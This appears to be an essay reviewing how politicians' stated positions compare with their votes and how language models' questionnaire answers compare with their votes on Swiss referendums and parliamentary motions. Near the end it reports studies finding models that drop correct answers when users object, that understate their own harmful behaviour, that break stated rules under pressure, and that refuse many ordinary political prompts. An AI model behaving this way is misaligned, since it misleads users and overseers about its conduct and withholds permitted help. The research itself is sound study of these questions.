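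The vote scores suggested that sitting Republicans had become more conservative. Among the 44 who served in the House throughout the period, the average rose from 0.54 to 0.64. But when Republican candidates answered the survey again two years later, their average score was only 0.008 higher, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. Democratic candidates' survey scores did not change either.

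New Republicans gave more conservative answers than the Republicans who had left. In the published version of their paper, Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder (2024) conclude that the replacement of departing members by new ones, particularly among Republicans, explains virtually all of the recent growth in polarisation. They found the largest changes on social and environmental issues. They attribute at least some of the additional change in vote scores to a different selection of votes, stronger party pressure, or both.

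The contrast between stable answers and shifting votes may be weaker than it looks, because the vote scores cover twelve years while most of the survey comparisons cover two. If the shift in Republicans' votes was steady, it was about 0.016 every two years. Even allowing for the different scales, a change that small could easily go undetected in the survey.

Tausanovitch and Warshaw, by contrast, found virtually all the polarisation among Democrats in their survey scores, but nearly all of it among Republicans in the votes. They regard this as evidence that the survey is a biased substitute for votes. Their survey scores came from Rogowski, who co-wrote the later paper, so the two teams did not simply use different surveys. The restriction to identical questions may explain part of the disagreement, but neither paper tests this directly.

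Candidates did change their answers on particular subjects. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, 69 of 139 candidates switched to supporting more money for defence intelligence, and only three switched the other way. After the federal minimum wage rose between the 1996 and 1998 surveys, 23 of 173 candidates stopped supporting an increase, and two began to support one. Moskowitz and colleagues take such changes as a sign that the answers express genuine beliefs. But politicians who merely followed public opinion might have changed their answers in the same way, at least after the attacks. The minimum wage example is another reason to date the answers in training data, because a candidate can stop supporting an increase once the wage reaches the level they wanted.

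### Different agendas and imperfect votes

Defenders of the survey can reasonably reply to Tausanovitch and Warshaw that, as in the Danish comparison, the scores can differ even if nobody breaks a promise, because the survey and the votes cover different subjects. For example, a Republican who is conservative on taxes and liberal on abortion would look moderate in a survey with many questions about abortion, but like a loyal conservative in a Congress that votes mostly on budgets.

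The mix of votes also changes over time. According to Moskowitz and colleagues, budgets and economic regulation accounted for 35 percent of House votes in 2005 and 2006 and 62 percent in 2011 and 2012. Party leaders can also choose votes that divide the parties. The survey also covers subjects unevenly. When the researchers analysed it by subject, splitting the six-option questions gave them 195 items on economic issues and only 18 on cultural ones.

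Votes can also misrepresent what members believe. In UChicago News' *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*, the political scientist Anthony Fowler explains that legislators sometimes vote "no" to signal dissatisfaction. A left-wing Democrat might vote with the Republicans against a Democratic bill because it doesn't go far enough, and a standard scaling method may count that vote as moderate. Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis developed a model that allows for such protest votes and applied it to House votes from 1889 to 2022.

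A weak correlation between answers and votes has several possible causes, including insincere answers, party pressure, protest votes and different subject matter. The left-right scores cannot distinguish these causes. Tausanovitch and Warshaw have the stronger argument if the aim is to forecast votes, because then it does not matter why the survey fails to predict them. If the aim is to learn what politicians believe, a mismatch between answers and votes may come from problems with either measure.

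### Environmental promises matched with votes

Matching individual answers with votes on the same subject, as the Swiss and Dutch researchers did, removes much of the agenda problem. Ringquist and Dasse (2004), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Campaign Promises*, matched answers on environmental policy from the 1996 survey with votes in the Congress of 1997 and 1998. Members voted consistently with their answers 73 percent of the time. The answers helped predict these votes even after the researchers accounted for party, campaign contributions and the member's previous environmental record.

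A later and more pessimistic study, *Campaign Promises, Democratic Governance, and Environmental Policy in the U.S. Congress* (Ringquist, Neshkova and Aamidor, 2013), found that members routinely broke their environmental promises. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, since a member who keeps 73 percent of promises still breaks more than a quarter. The later study also found that members were much more likely to break promises to protect the environment than promises in the opposite direction. Because these errors do not cancel out, a model trained only on the promises would probably overstate how much environmental legislation members were willing to support.

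A project funded by the US National Science Foundation planned the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. According to the grant database Grantome, the project would compare survey answers and campaign website statements with votes in Congress and twelve state legislatures, and try to explain when legislators depart from their stated positions. The grant description contains no results.

Other political communication may be even less informative about votes than survey answers are. Wynes, Dickau and colleagues (2022), in *Frequent pro-climate messaging does not predict pro-climate voting by United States legislators*, found no link between how often legislators promoted climate action and how they voted on it.

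*When Climate Hits Home* reports that Democrats from districts with many jobs in carbon-intensive industries were less likely than other Democrats to campaign for environmental policies, but had similarly strong environmental voting records. A model trained on their campaign statements would learn of a division within the party that barely affects its votes, while one trained only on the votes would not learn that these Democrats present themselves differently to voters.

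## Voting guides and language models built on recorded votes

Developers who distrust campaign statements can take parties' positions from recorded votes instead. Voting guides in Germany and Switzerland already match voters with politicians this way. Researchers have begun to compare language models' output with parliamentary votes, mostly to test the models rather than to train them.

### Germany's Real-O-Mat

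FragDenStaat's *Real-O-Mat* is a website where voters compare their views with how parties voted in the last parliamentary term. FragDenStaat, a donation-funded non-profit, offered it for the state elections in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September 2026 and in Berlin two weeks later. The organisation advertises the tool as a reality check instead of election promises and stresses that it does not recommend a party.

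The version for the 2025 federal election had 20 statements drawn from votes in the Bundestag, the German parliament, according to the technology site Basic Thinking (2025). The promise-based Wahl-O-Mat had 38. Another guide, DeinWal, let users choose "yes", "no" or "abstain" on 23 Bundestag votes from 2021 to 2025. According to heise online's *Bundestag election*, it then showed which parties had voted the same way and calculated the user's percentage match with each party.

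Anyone who builds a voting guide from recorded votes has to choose a few votes from a term and turn parliamentary motions into questions that voters can answer. The wording of a question can easily change the position it attributes to a member. A guide that turned the Swiss vote of June 2023 into "Should 16-year-olds be allowed to vote?" would be easy to understand, but it would credit members with a decision they had not yet made. A developer who converts votes into training examples faces the same choice of wording for every vote.

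A guide based on votes also covers fewer parties. The Wahl-O-Mat for Saxony-Anhalt included all 15 parties admitted to the election, according to Müller's *Wahl-O-Mat in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026), while Real-O-Mat covers only those that sat in the outgoing parliament. Because coalition partners tend to vote together, a guide based on votes may make two governing parties look more alike than their programmes are. Real-O-Mat was still new in August 2026, when the Wahl-O-Mat had just set a user record in the state, according to ntv's *Real-O-Mat bietet Wahlhilfe zur Landtagswahl* (2026).

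### Switzerland's Parlameter

Parlameter, a tool built by the Institute for Swiss Economic Policy at the University of Lucerne, lets users vote on 18 federal referendums from two legislative periods and see how often each member of parliament and party voted the same way, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government in-line with Swiss population, study shows*. The tool largely avoids the problem of turning votes into questions, because Swiss citizens and members of parliament often decide on the same proposal.

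With only 18 referendums, a single vote changes the match by almost six percentage points, so small differences between members mean little. Smartvote asks 30 or 75 questions and includes candidates who have never sat in parliament. Marco Portmann, who leads the Parlameter project, regards it as a supplement to smartvote, not a competitor.

The institute also compared parliament's decisions with the referendum results. The National Council agreed with the majority of voters 66.5 percent of the time and the upper house, the Council of States, 74.9 percent. Agreement has fluctuated between 60 and 72 percent since 1995, with no sign that parliament and voters increasingly disagree. The congruence rates in the smartvote studies instead compare members' votes with their own earlier answers, so a member with a perfect rate may still have voted against the popular majority.

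The referendums are also an unrepresentative sample of Swiss legislation. Constitutional changes always go to a popular vote, but most other laws do so only if 50,000 citizens or eight cantons demand it (Benesch, Bütler and Hofer, 2015, *Transparency in Parliamentary Voting*). The sample therefore omits laws that nobody challenges, on which parliament and the public probably agree more often.

### Recorded votes as a test for language models

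In their study of the European Parliament, Kreutner and colleagues used recorded votes only to score the predictions that existing models made from members' profiles and debate speeches. They chose Llama 3 because its training data should end before January 2024, when the first of these votes took place, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the results.

About 77 percent of the votes were in favour, 17 percent were against and 6 percent were abstentions. A program that always predicts "for" would therefore be right 77 percent of the time without knowing anything about politics. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers used the weighted F1 score, which starts with a separate score for each of the three options:

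$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the model's predictions of an option that are correct, and recall is the share of the real votes for that option that the model predicts correctly. The program that always predicts "for" has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1 on that option, so it scores 0.87 there and zero on the other two options. Weighting each score by how common the option is gives 0.77 times 0.87, or a baseline of about 0.67. The best model scored higher, at 0.793.

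That model also correctly predicted a party group's majority position in 86 percent of cases. It seems to have contained more information about parties than about individuals. In a test with a smaller model, the member's name alone produced a score of 0.681, barely above the baseline. Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding the rest of the profile raised it only to 0.728.

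Without a profile, the two largest models voted for all but four of the 47 proposals, which put them closest to the centre-left and liberal groups. With profiles, all the models were least accurate for members on the far left and far right. When the researchers gave the larger Llama 3 model speeches that argued the opposite, its predictions also changed more for these members than for centrists. A developer who wants a model to represent many viewpoints should therefore check the results for each party, because a good overall score can hide poor results for the parties furthest from the model's own tendencies.

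Kreutner and colleagues found that models wrote plausible arguments that used details from a politician's life to justify a position the politician had not taken in the vote. Even when a model predicts the vote correctly, its explanation can't be checked against the official record, because the record doesn't include reasons.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, 2026) also uses votes as a benchmark rather than as training data, to test models' own political leanings. Besides the motions from the Dutch parliament, the test covers 10,584 Norwegian motions, on which Chen compares the models' choices with those of 9 parties, and 2,480 Spanish motions, on which the comparison is with 10 parties. Chen then places models and parties on the same two-dimensional map, using the scales of a survey in which political scientists rate European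 parties.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) does something similar for the United States. The researchers collected 1,221 floor votes from the 110th to the 119th Congress, told each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, and asked how it would vote. They used a version of NOMINATE to place the models on the same scale as real legislators. In an updated version, the models span nearly the whole distance between the two parties, with GPT 5.4 among the most conservative and the small Llama 3.2 1B among the most liberal.

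The researchers left out committee and procedural votes because it is hard to give a model enough context for them. This also removes many of the votes on which Ansolabehere and colleagues found party influence to be most common. The remaining votes may therefore be somewhat better evidence of legislators' own opinions, but they give a less complete picture of how Congress works.

*Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) tests models after further training by having them simulate votes on bills in Congress and comparing the results with real members' ideology scores. Values near zero indicate a close match. After training, the small model Phi-2 scored 0.375 for the centre but 2.364 for the right wing. Training especially improved the match for centrist positions, but it made neighbouring positions on the left harder to tell apart. A model that merges neighbouring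 viewpoints is of limited use for pluralistic alignment, even if it matches the centre well.

Other programs do learn from votes. Kreutner and colleagues note that most recent methods for predicting votes need large amounts of past voting or social media data for each politician. In the European Parliament, conventional machine-learning methods had done only slightly better than always predicting the most common vote. These programs predict votes but do not explain a party's position to a user, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well a chatbot trained on votes would represent that party.

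### Party discipline and public votes

All these tests treat the vote as the correct answer, but a vote is imperfect evidence of what a politician values, partly because of party discipline.

A voting reform in the Swiss upper house allowed Benesch, Bütler and Hofer to separate party pressure from members' own views. Until the end of 2013, members voted by show of hands, and anyone who wanted to know how one of them had voted had to search through videos. In spring 2014, halfway through the term, the chamber introduced electronic voting and began publishing individual votes online. Members' convictions presumably did not change then, so a sudden change in their votes would suggest outside pressure.

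The researchers collected almost 300 final votes from the 2011 to 2015 term, using the videos for the earlier ones. The National Council, which had published its members' votes online since 2007, served as a comparison. Both chambers hold final votes on identical texts, usually on the same day. The researchers could therefore calculate the effect of publication as follows:

$$\text{effect} = (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}) - (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}})$$

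Here $U$ is the share of votes in which members of the upper house broke with their party, and $N$ is the same share in the National Council. Suppose $U$ fell from 12 to 10 percent and $N$ rose from 9 to 10 percent. The effect would be the change in $U$ minus the change in $N$, or minus 3 percentage points.

The actual estimate was very close to this invented one. After the reform, members of the upper house were 2.9 percentage points less likely to break with their party. Benesch and colleagues found the strongest effect among the Social Democrats and the People's Party, the two largest parties at either end of the political spectrum. They found no such shift in the previous term, when the voting procedure stayed the same, so the approaching election is unlikely to explain the change.

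A later version of *Transparency in Parliamentary Voting* (Benesch, Bütler and Hofer, 2016) presents two findings that suggest publication made members pay more attention to their parties rather than to voters. After the reform, two members from the same canton but different parties voted together less often if their parties disagreed. Members with safe seats, who have less to fear from voters, also changed their voting more than those with marginal seats.

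This can be reconciled with the finding by Schwarz and colleagues that National Council members kept their smartvote positions more often in published votes. Most members' answers agree with their party group's line, so members who vote with the group more often also keep more of their promises. Publication puts the few members whose answers conflict with the group's line under pressure both to follow the group and to keep their promises.

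The 2.9-point effect is small, and the share of bills that passed did not change. However, final votes are likely to understate the effect, because Swiss parties are usually united on them anyway. The same politician, with the same opinions, can also look more loyal in data from 2015 than in data from 2013. A developer who trained a model on both years might mistake a change in voting procedure for less disagreement within the parties.

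### Ideology and party pressure in US states

Evidence from American state legislatures suggests that party pressure on individual votes may be less important. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, studied 33 laws in ten states that citizens had challenged in a referendum between 2000 and 2022. He compared 4,192 votes by legislators with the referendum result in each legislator's own district. A vote counts as congruent if it agrees with the district's majority:

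| Group of votes | Agreed with the district's majority |
|---|---|
| All votes | 66.3% |
| Laws that voters upheld | 79.6% |
| Laws that voters repealed | 48.8% |
| The legislator's ideology agreed with the majority | 92.9% |
| The legislator's ideology conflicted with the majority | 27.9% |

The last two rows show the main result. When legislators' general ideology conflicted with what their district wanted, they followed their ideology 72 percent of the time. Close elections and term limits made little difference. Honest mistakes about public opinion can't explain most of the votes against district opinion, because these votes were common even where the district's majority was large. In 2000, Alaska's legislature passed a law on wolf hunting that overrode a ban voters had approved less than four years earlier. Voters then rejected the law in 29 of the 40 House districts.

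Matsusaka tested for party pressure by assuming that party leaders press members harder when a vote is close. As expected, legislators whose ideology conflicted with their district sided with it much less often on close votes. Across all legislators, however, the effect was modest. In one estimate, a legislator's vote was 2.9 percentage points less likely to agree with the district when the result was nearly tied than when the margin was ten points. When Matsusaka compared different votes by the same legislator, the difference shrank to about 0.9 points, which he could not distinguish from zero. Among laws that voters upheld, legislators agreed with their district more often on close votes than on others.

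Even if ideology explains most votes, votes may not be good evidence of politicians' values, because Matsusaka's ideology scores come from legislators' past votes. He acknowledges that the scores could also reflect party pressure or constituents' opinions, although he gives several reasons to treat them as ideology, such as their stability over a career. His findings also hold when he replaces the scores with party membership, so they cannot show whether a Republican votes conservatively from conviction or because Republicans usually do. A test based on close votes would also miss any pressure that a party applies to every vote.

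In Matsusaka's data, legislators and their districts had the same general ideology in 88 percent of cases. Most votes against the district's majority occurred when voters departed from their party's usual position and the legislator kept to it, for instance when a Republican district favoured a minimum wage. A model trained on legislators' votes to represent their supporters would also make conservative and progressive voters look more consistent than they are.

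### Packages, agendas and tactical votes

A single vote often covers several decisions. In the Swiss parliament, members first vote on individual amendments and then on the whole text. For example, a pension bill might raise both the retirement age and the smallest pensions. A left-wing member who dislikes the first part may still vote "yes" to get the second, and a developer who labels this vote "supports a higher retirement age" would misrepresent the member. Votes on the amendments would show the member's position on each part, but final votes are often easier to obtain and compare.

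The choice of votes matters too. Members can vote only on proposals that reach the floor, and researchers then narrow the selection further. Kreutner and colleagues included only votes that had their own press release and debate. This excluded every vote on the European Union's package of migration and asylum laws, one of the most disputed subjects in European politics, because the package had one joint debate and no separate press releases.

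Some votes are tactical. Kreutner and colleagues found that most abstentions in their data came from groups that opposed the majority on most proposals. Groups that form a majority can rarely abstain without risking defeat. An abstention may therefore reflect a group's place in parliament more than doubts about the proposal. Members can also abstain to avoid taking sides when their national party and European group disagree. None of the models predicted abstentions well, perhaps because a simulated politician faces no consequences for defying either side.

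### Absences and unrecorded votes

Absent members leave no recorded position. If all 710 members in the European data had taken part in all 47 votes, the dataset would contain 33,370 decisions. It contains 27,770, about 17 percent fewer, although some of the gap may be due to members who served for only part of the period. The parliament does not record why a member did not vote, so a missing vote may be due to illness, another appointment or a wish to avoid taking sides.

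Many votes leave no public record of who voted how. In the European Parliament, only roll-call votes show each member's choice. The Swiss upper house held one roll-call vote between 2003 and 2007 and none in the next four years. Benesch and colleagues cite a survey of 92 parliaments, of which 20 published all their votes and 23 published none. Most of the others published only certain types of vote or votes for which someone had requested a roll call.

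Published votes may differ from unpublished ones. In Switzerland, parties were more united in votes that the National Council published automatically than in those it published on request or not at all. Most researchers consider this selection a serious source of bias, although one study that Benesch and colleagues cite found the bias negligible. If the bias is real, a model trained on published votes will tend to underestimate disagreement within parties.

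Even the official result can be wrong. In 2012 the Swiss upper house announced that it had rejected a bill on snakeskin imports by 19 votes to 18, with the chamber's president casting the deciding vote. An independent organisation, Politnetz, had filmed the session and counted 19 votes to 17 in favour, and the chamber had to vote again.

### People without a voting record

Most candidates for parliament are never elected, so they have no parliamentary voting record. More than 4,900 candidates completed the smartvote questionnaire in 2023, but the two Swiss chambers have 246 seats. Even if every elected member had answered, only about one in twenty of these candidates would have a voting record. The unelected candidates include many young people and members of small parties, whose views a model meant to represent many viewpoints ought to cover.

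New parties have no voting record at their first election, even if they are popular. A long-established party can also be hard to assess from votes if it has just returned to parliament after a term without seats, or has changed its programme since the last election. Its old votes may reflect leaders and priorities it no longer has.

Ordinary citizens are also missing, and members of parliament do not represent them all equally well. In the Parlameter data, the Swiss parliament agreed with the majority of men 67.9 percent of the time and with the majority of women 63.5 percent. Swissinfo reports that parties from left to right also represented high earners better than others. Across the referendums, the small Evangelical People's Party represented low earners better than the Social Democrats or the People's Party, which many people think of as parties for low earners. A developer who used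 only votes to represent low earners could therefore choose the wrong party.

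## Language models' answers to a questionnaire and to real referendums

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested whether a language model's answers to a political questionnaire show how it handles political decisions in general, as researchers often assume when they use one to find out where a model leans. Dozens of models answered the smartvote questionnaire, and some of them also voted on real Swiss referendums. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire but with centrist parties on the referendums.

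Barmettler used the models as released and trained none of them on smartvote answers, so the results cannot show whether a model like the one Stammbach and colleagues built would argue for one position and vote for another. The results still matter for checking such a model, because the obvious way to check it is with a questionnaire.

### The questionnaire and the ballot

Barmettler asked 72 models smartvote's 75 questions from 2023 in German and told them to choose one of the four standard answers without explaining it. Each prompt also contained smartvote's background information and its arguments for and against the proposal. Barmettler then dropped eight questions about public spending and also excluded six models, mostly because these models had refused too many questions. Barmettler compared the remaining 66 models' answers with those of 184 members of the National Council from the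 six largest parties.

The measure of agreement squares the difference between two answers on the scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{agreement} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{average of }(\text{model's answer} - \text{party's answer})^2}{100^2}\right)$$

A model that answers "rather yes" (75) agrees about 94 percent with a member who answered "yes", 75 percent with one who answered "rather no" and 44 percent with one who answered "no".

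In the second test, Barmettler asked nine leading models from different companies about 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. The prompts used the official booklet that Swiss voters receive, in German, French, Italian and Romansh. The shortest version contained only a summary, the next added factual background, and the longest included the arguments for and against. The models had to answer "yes" or "no". Barmettler compared their answers with the parties' official voting recommendations, leaving out cases where a party had made none.

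The main analysis uses the short German version. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98 percent of those prompts, so the comparison includes only eight models. When given the full text, Gemini refused 13 percent.

### A shift from the left to the centre

On the questionnaire, all 66 models were to the left of the average member of parliament. Barmettler found no detectable difference between Chinese and Western models, or between open and closed ones. Agreement among leading models from 19 families was 92.3 percent, compared with 88.6 percent among politicians from the same party.

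To compare the two tests, Barmettler ordered the six parties from left to right and calculated a rank correlation for each of the eight models. The correlation is −1 if a model's agreement with the parties falls with every step to the right and +1 if it rises with every step. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums.

The positive number does not mean that the models agreed most with the right. The following figures are invented, with the Centre party, successor to the Christian Democrats, in fourth place:

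| Party | Place from the left | Agreement | Rank of agreement, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 1 | 45% | 1 |
| Greens | 2 | 55% | 3 |
| Green Liberals | 3 | 60% | 4 |
| Centre | 4 | 75% | 6 |
| FDP | 5 | 70% | 5 |
| People's Party | 6 | 50% | 2 |

The rank correlation depends on the difference $d$ between the two ranks in each row. The squared differences add up to 22, so for six parties:

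$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 22}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.37$$

This model agrees most with the Centre and little with the parties at either end of the political spectrum, yet its correlation is positive. The actual results were similar. Five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre on the referendums, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most with the Green Liberals on both the referendums and the questionnaire. On average, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 37 percentage points less on the referendums than on the questionnaire, and with the FDP 6 points less.

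A paired test of the eight models gave a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible with eight pairs, because all eight correlations moved in the same direction. If each had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of this would have been 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128.

Barmettler also found that the models furthest to the left on the questionnaire were not the ones that sided most with the Social Democrats against the People's Party on the referendums. The correlation was −0.25, with a p-value of 0.55.

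### Models that nearly always vote "no"

Grok 4.20 answered "yes" to only 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large to 8. Barmettler classified 23 of the proposals as progressive and 17 as conservative. Grok rejected 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78 and 88 percent. Barmettler interprets this as an aversion to change rather than a left-wing or right-wing bias.

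A model that always votes "no" agrees with each party exactly as often as that party recommends "no". Its apparent closeness to a party therefore depends on which proposals came to a vote and reveals nothing about its views on taxes or pensions. Grok and Mistral come close to always voting "no", so their results are weak evidence about the political centre. The shift does not depend on them, since a test of only the other six models, all moving in the same direction, would have given a p-value of about 0.03.

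### Different answers in different languages

The language of the question made almost no difference for some models and a large one for others:

| Model | "Yes" in German | French | Italian | Romansh | Same answer in all four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83% |
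| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50% |

Only Llama and Mistral showed statistically significant differences between languages. Mistral's 82 percent in Romansh leaves out the 42 percent of Romansh prompts that the model refused. Counting those refusals as "no" would lower the figure to about 48 percent. Grok's answers were consistent partly because it voted "no" so often. Random answers in each language, drawn at Grok's four "yes" rates, would still match in all four languages about 61 percent of the time.

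German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss voters often disagree. Barmettler found no significant correlation between their disagreements and the differences between the models' German and French answers, although the test had only slightly more than an even chance of detecting a moderate correlation. This is another reason to check each party's positions separately in every language when a model is trained mostly on German comments.

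### Problems with the comparison

The two tests differ in much more than whether the decision is real, including in the number of possible answers. Reducing four answers to two can in principle reverse the order of the parties, although Barmettler argues that it cannot. Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to ten questions. One party answers "yes" to eight and "no" to two, while another answers "rather yes" to seven and "rather no" to three. On the four-point scale, the model agrees more with the second party, by 92.5 to 84 percent. If only "yes" and "no" count, it agrees more with the first, by 80 to 70 percent.

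The same example suggests that the scale did not cause the shift. The four-point formula favours parties with moderate answers, which Barmettler acknowledges may slightly inflate agreement with the centre. Moving to "yes" and "no" removes that advantage, so the centre parties should have lost more agreement than the left, but they lost less.

The change of benchmark is harder to dismiss, because the questionnaire results compare models with what individual members said before an election, while the referendum results compare them with official party recommendations. If the Social Democrats' recommendations differ from what their members told smartvote, a model whose answers are consistent will seem to move away from the party. Barmettler compared the questionnaire and the referendums as wholes. Pairing referendums with smartvote questions on the same proposal, as Schwarz and colleagues did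 with votes in parliament, could have reduced this problem.

The questionnaire and the referendums also cover different topics. Left-wing parties recommended change more often than other parties in these referendums, so a model that rejects many proposals agrees less with the left without becoming more right-wing. Barmettler favours this explanation for the models' shift. It fits Grok and Mistral well, but in German the other six models voted "yes" on 45 to 65 percent of the proposals. Reluctance to change can explain their shift only if they approved a considerably larger share of the proposals on the questionnaire.

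All eight models were also tested on the same 48 proposals. The p-value of 0.008 is calculated with the models as the sample, so it doesn't indicate whether another 48 referendums would produce the same pattern. If this selection happened to put the left-wing parties in an unusual position, it would have affected the results for every model.

Eight models are also too few to establish that questionnaire positions and referendum votes are unrelated. The correlation of −0.25 doesn't show a link, but it is only weak evidence against one, because a rank correlation among eight models must reach roughly 0.74 in either direction to be statistically significant. The models' questionnaire positions were also close together, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

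Barmettler describes smartvote as abstract and the referendums as concrete decisions with trade-offs and counterarguments, but smartvote's question about a minimum wage specifies 4,000 francs a month. Seeing counterarguments cannot explain the shift, because the questionnaire prompts included arguments from both sides and the short referendum texts included none. The short length of the referendum texts probably matters less, since each model gave the same answer across all three versions in 81 to 96 percent of cases.

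A more serious problem is that the models may have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 in which the winning side received 55 percent or less. Barmettler accepts that memorization could explain this, but argues that it could not explain the shift to the centre, because knowing the outcome does not determine which party a model agrees with. That is incorrect, because a model that repeats the outcomes agrees with each party exactly as often as that party was on the winning side. In Switzerland the centre parties usually win most often, so memorization could also produce the shift.

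Barmettler checked for memorisation by comparing referendums held before and after each model's release, and found no significant drop in agreement with the results. But Barmettler gives figures for only two models, Command A and Llama 4 Maverick, and each had only eight later referendums. With so few referendums, the fall in Llama's agreement from 75 to 62.5 percent could be chance or a real effect.

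### Left-leaning votes on parliamentary motions

Models do not always move to the centre when they vote on real proposals. Chen asked models to vote for or against thousands of parliamentary motions. In the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with the far right. Asking for yes-or-no votes and comparing them with parties' positions therefore does not by itself produce Barmettler's result. On Chen's map of Dutch parties, however, the models were centre-left on economic policy and close to moderate parties such as the CDA on cultural questions.

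The two studies are hard to compare because Chen tested older and mostly smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The choice of proposals could also have affected Chen's results in the opposite direction, since a model that tends to answer "for" will agree most with parties that support many motions.

Chen also added a party's name to each motion without otherwise changing the text. Support fell most consistently when the party was right-wing. The same model can therefore be placed at a different political position depending on whether the test includes party labels.

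Barmettler's evidence supports the conclusion that a model's apparent closeness to a party can change with the questions, the benchmark and, for some models, the language. It does not establish that models stop giving left-wing answers once a decision is real. The referendum answers respond to real proposals, but they are also stated positions, because a chatbot's answer doesn't change any law.

### Hypothetical choices and actual tasks

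The same objection applies to an earlier study outside politics, *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025). Gu, Wang and Han wrote 23 questions about general principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They gave the models ten paraphrases of each question, then described specific situations in which the models had to choose between two actions. They called the general answers stated preferences and the specific choices revealed preferences.

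The researchers measured the gap as the difference between how often a model favoured a principle in general and how often it followed that principle in the specific situations. A model that endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but follows it in half of the situations has a gap of 0.4. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on 84 percent of the general questions.

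A second measure, KL divergence, gives more weight to departures from an answer that the model had given almost every time. If an answer's share falls from 90 to 50 percent or from 60 to 20 percent, the deviation is 0.4 in both cases, but the divergence is 0.51 in the first and 0.33 in the second. GPT averaged 0.697 and Gemini 0.424. Gu and colleagues conclude that context affects GPT's internal reasoning more strongly. But both measures come from counts of the same answers, so the difference may only mean that GPT answered the general questions more consistently.

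Some of the deviations are not contradictions. GPT accepted sacrificing one person to save five, and it made a self-driving car swerve when this would kill one person instead of five, but not when swerving would kill two. Someone could consistently hold all three views, because the general question was about sacrificing one life.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that these choices were hypothetical, so the experiment did not test revealed preferences. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the chosen one. The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and they preferred explaining concepts to making ethical judgements. Each choice had a small consequence, because the model then had to do the task it chose. A comparable political test would have to give a model a decision that it then carries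 out, such as choosing which of two policy briefs to write.

### How the format changes the gap

The same models can appear consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers they are allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. They asked each model which of two values mattered more, then gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflicted. They ranked the values from each set of answers and correlated the two rankings.

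In the basic version, the models had to pick a side every time, and the correlations varied widely. The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, this raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few clear choices remained for a reliable ranking.

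Allowing neutral answers probably raised the correlation by removing weak preferences. Without a neutral option, a model has to answer smartvote's policy questions even when it has no clear preference. Swiss politicians, too, kept their strong answers far more often than their weak ones. A developer could ask each question several times in different wordings and give less weight to answers that change.

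Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by adding a model's own ranking of values to its instructions before it saw the dilemmas. This helped a few models slightly, but the rankings often matched less well than before, especially for the Claude models. Telling a model which values it has stated therefore does not reliably make it act on them.

Other work has found similar problems with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that prompt wording and additional training changed models' scores, but the settings that control how a model selects words did not. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) suggests that small models may score near the centre because they barely respond to the content of the questions. A central score can therefore come from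 moderate views, from opposing answers that cancel out, or from a model that hardly distinguishes between proposals.

### Asking models what they would do

Developers could also ask a model directly how it would behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this approach on 12 model versions with nine sets of behavioural tests. In one set, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, and compared this with the model's own prediction for each subject.

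When the models received only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions about themselves and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour about as well (0.28), and the average behaviour of other models predicted it much better (0.53). Similarly, American candidates' survey answers look less informative when researchers compare them with a prediction from party alone. The models' answers about themselves also understated harmful behaviour compared with their answers about AI agents in general.

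In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models expressed strong commitment to their rules in every run, but broke them under pressure in 2.9 to 6.2 percent of runs. Because the stated commitment was always strong, it did not help predict which runs would fail. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that across 4,941 scenarios, models often wrote dialogue that did not match the values they had expressed, even when they reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue improved the match more than intervening in the reasoning did.

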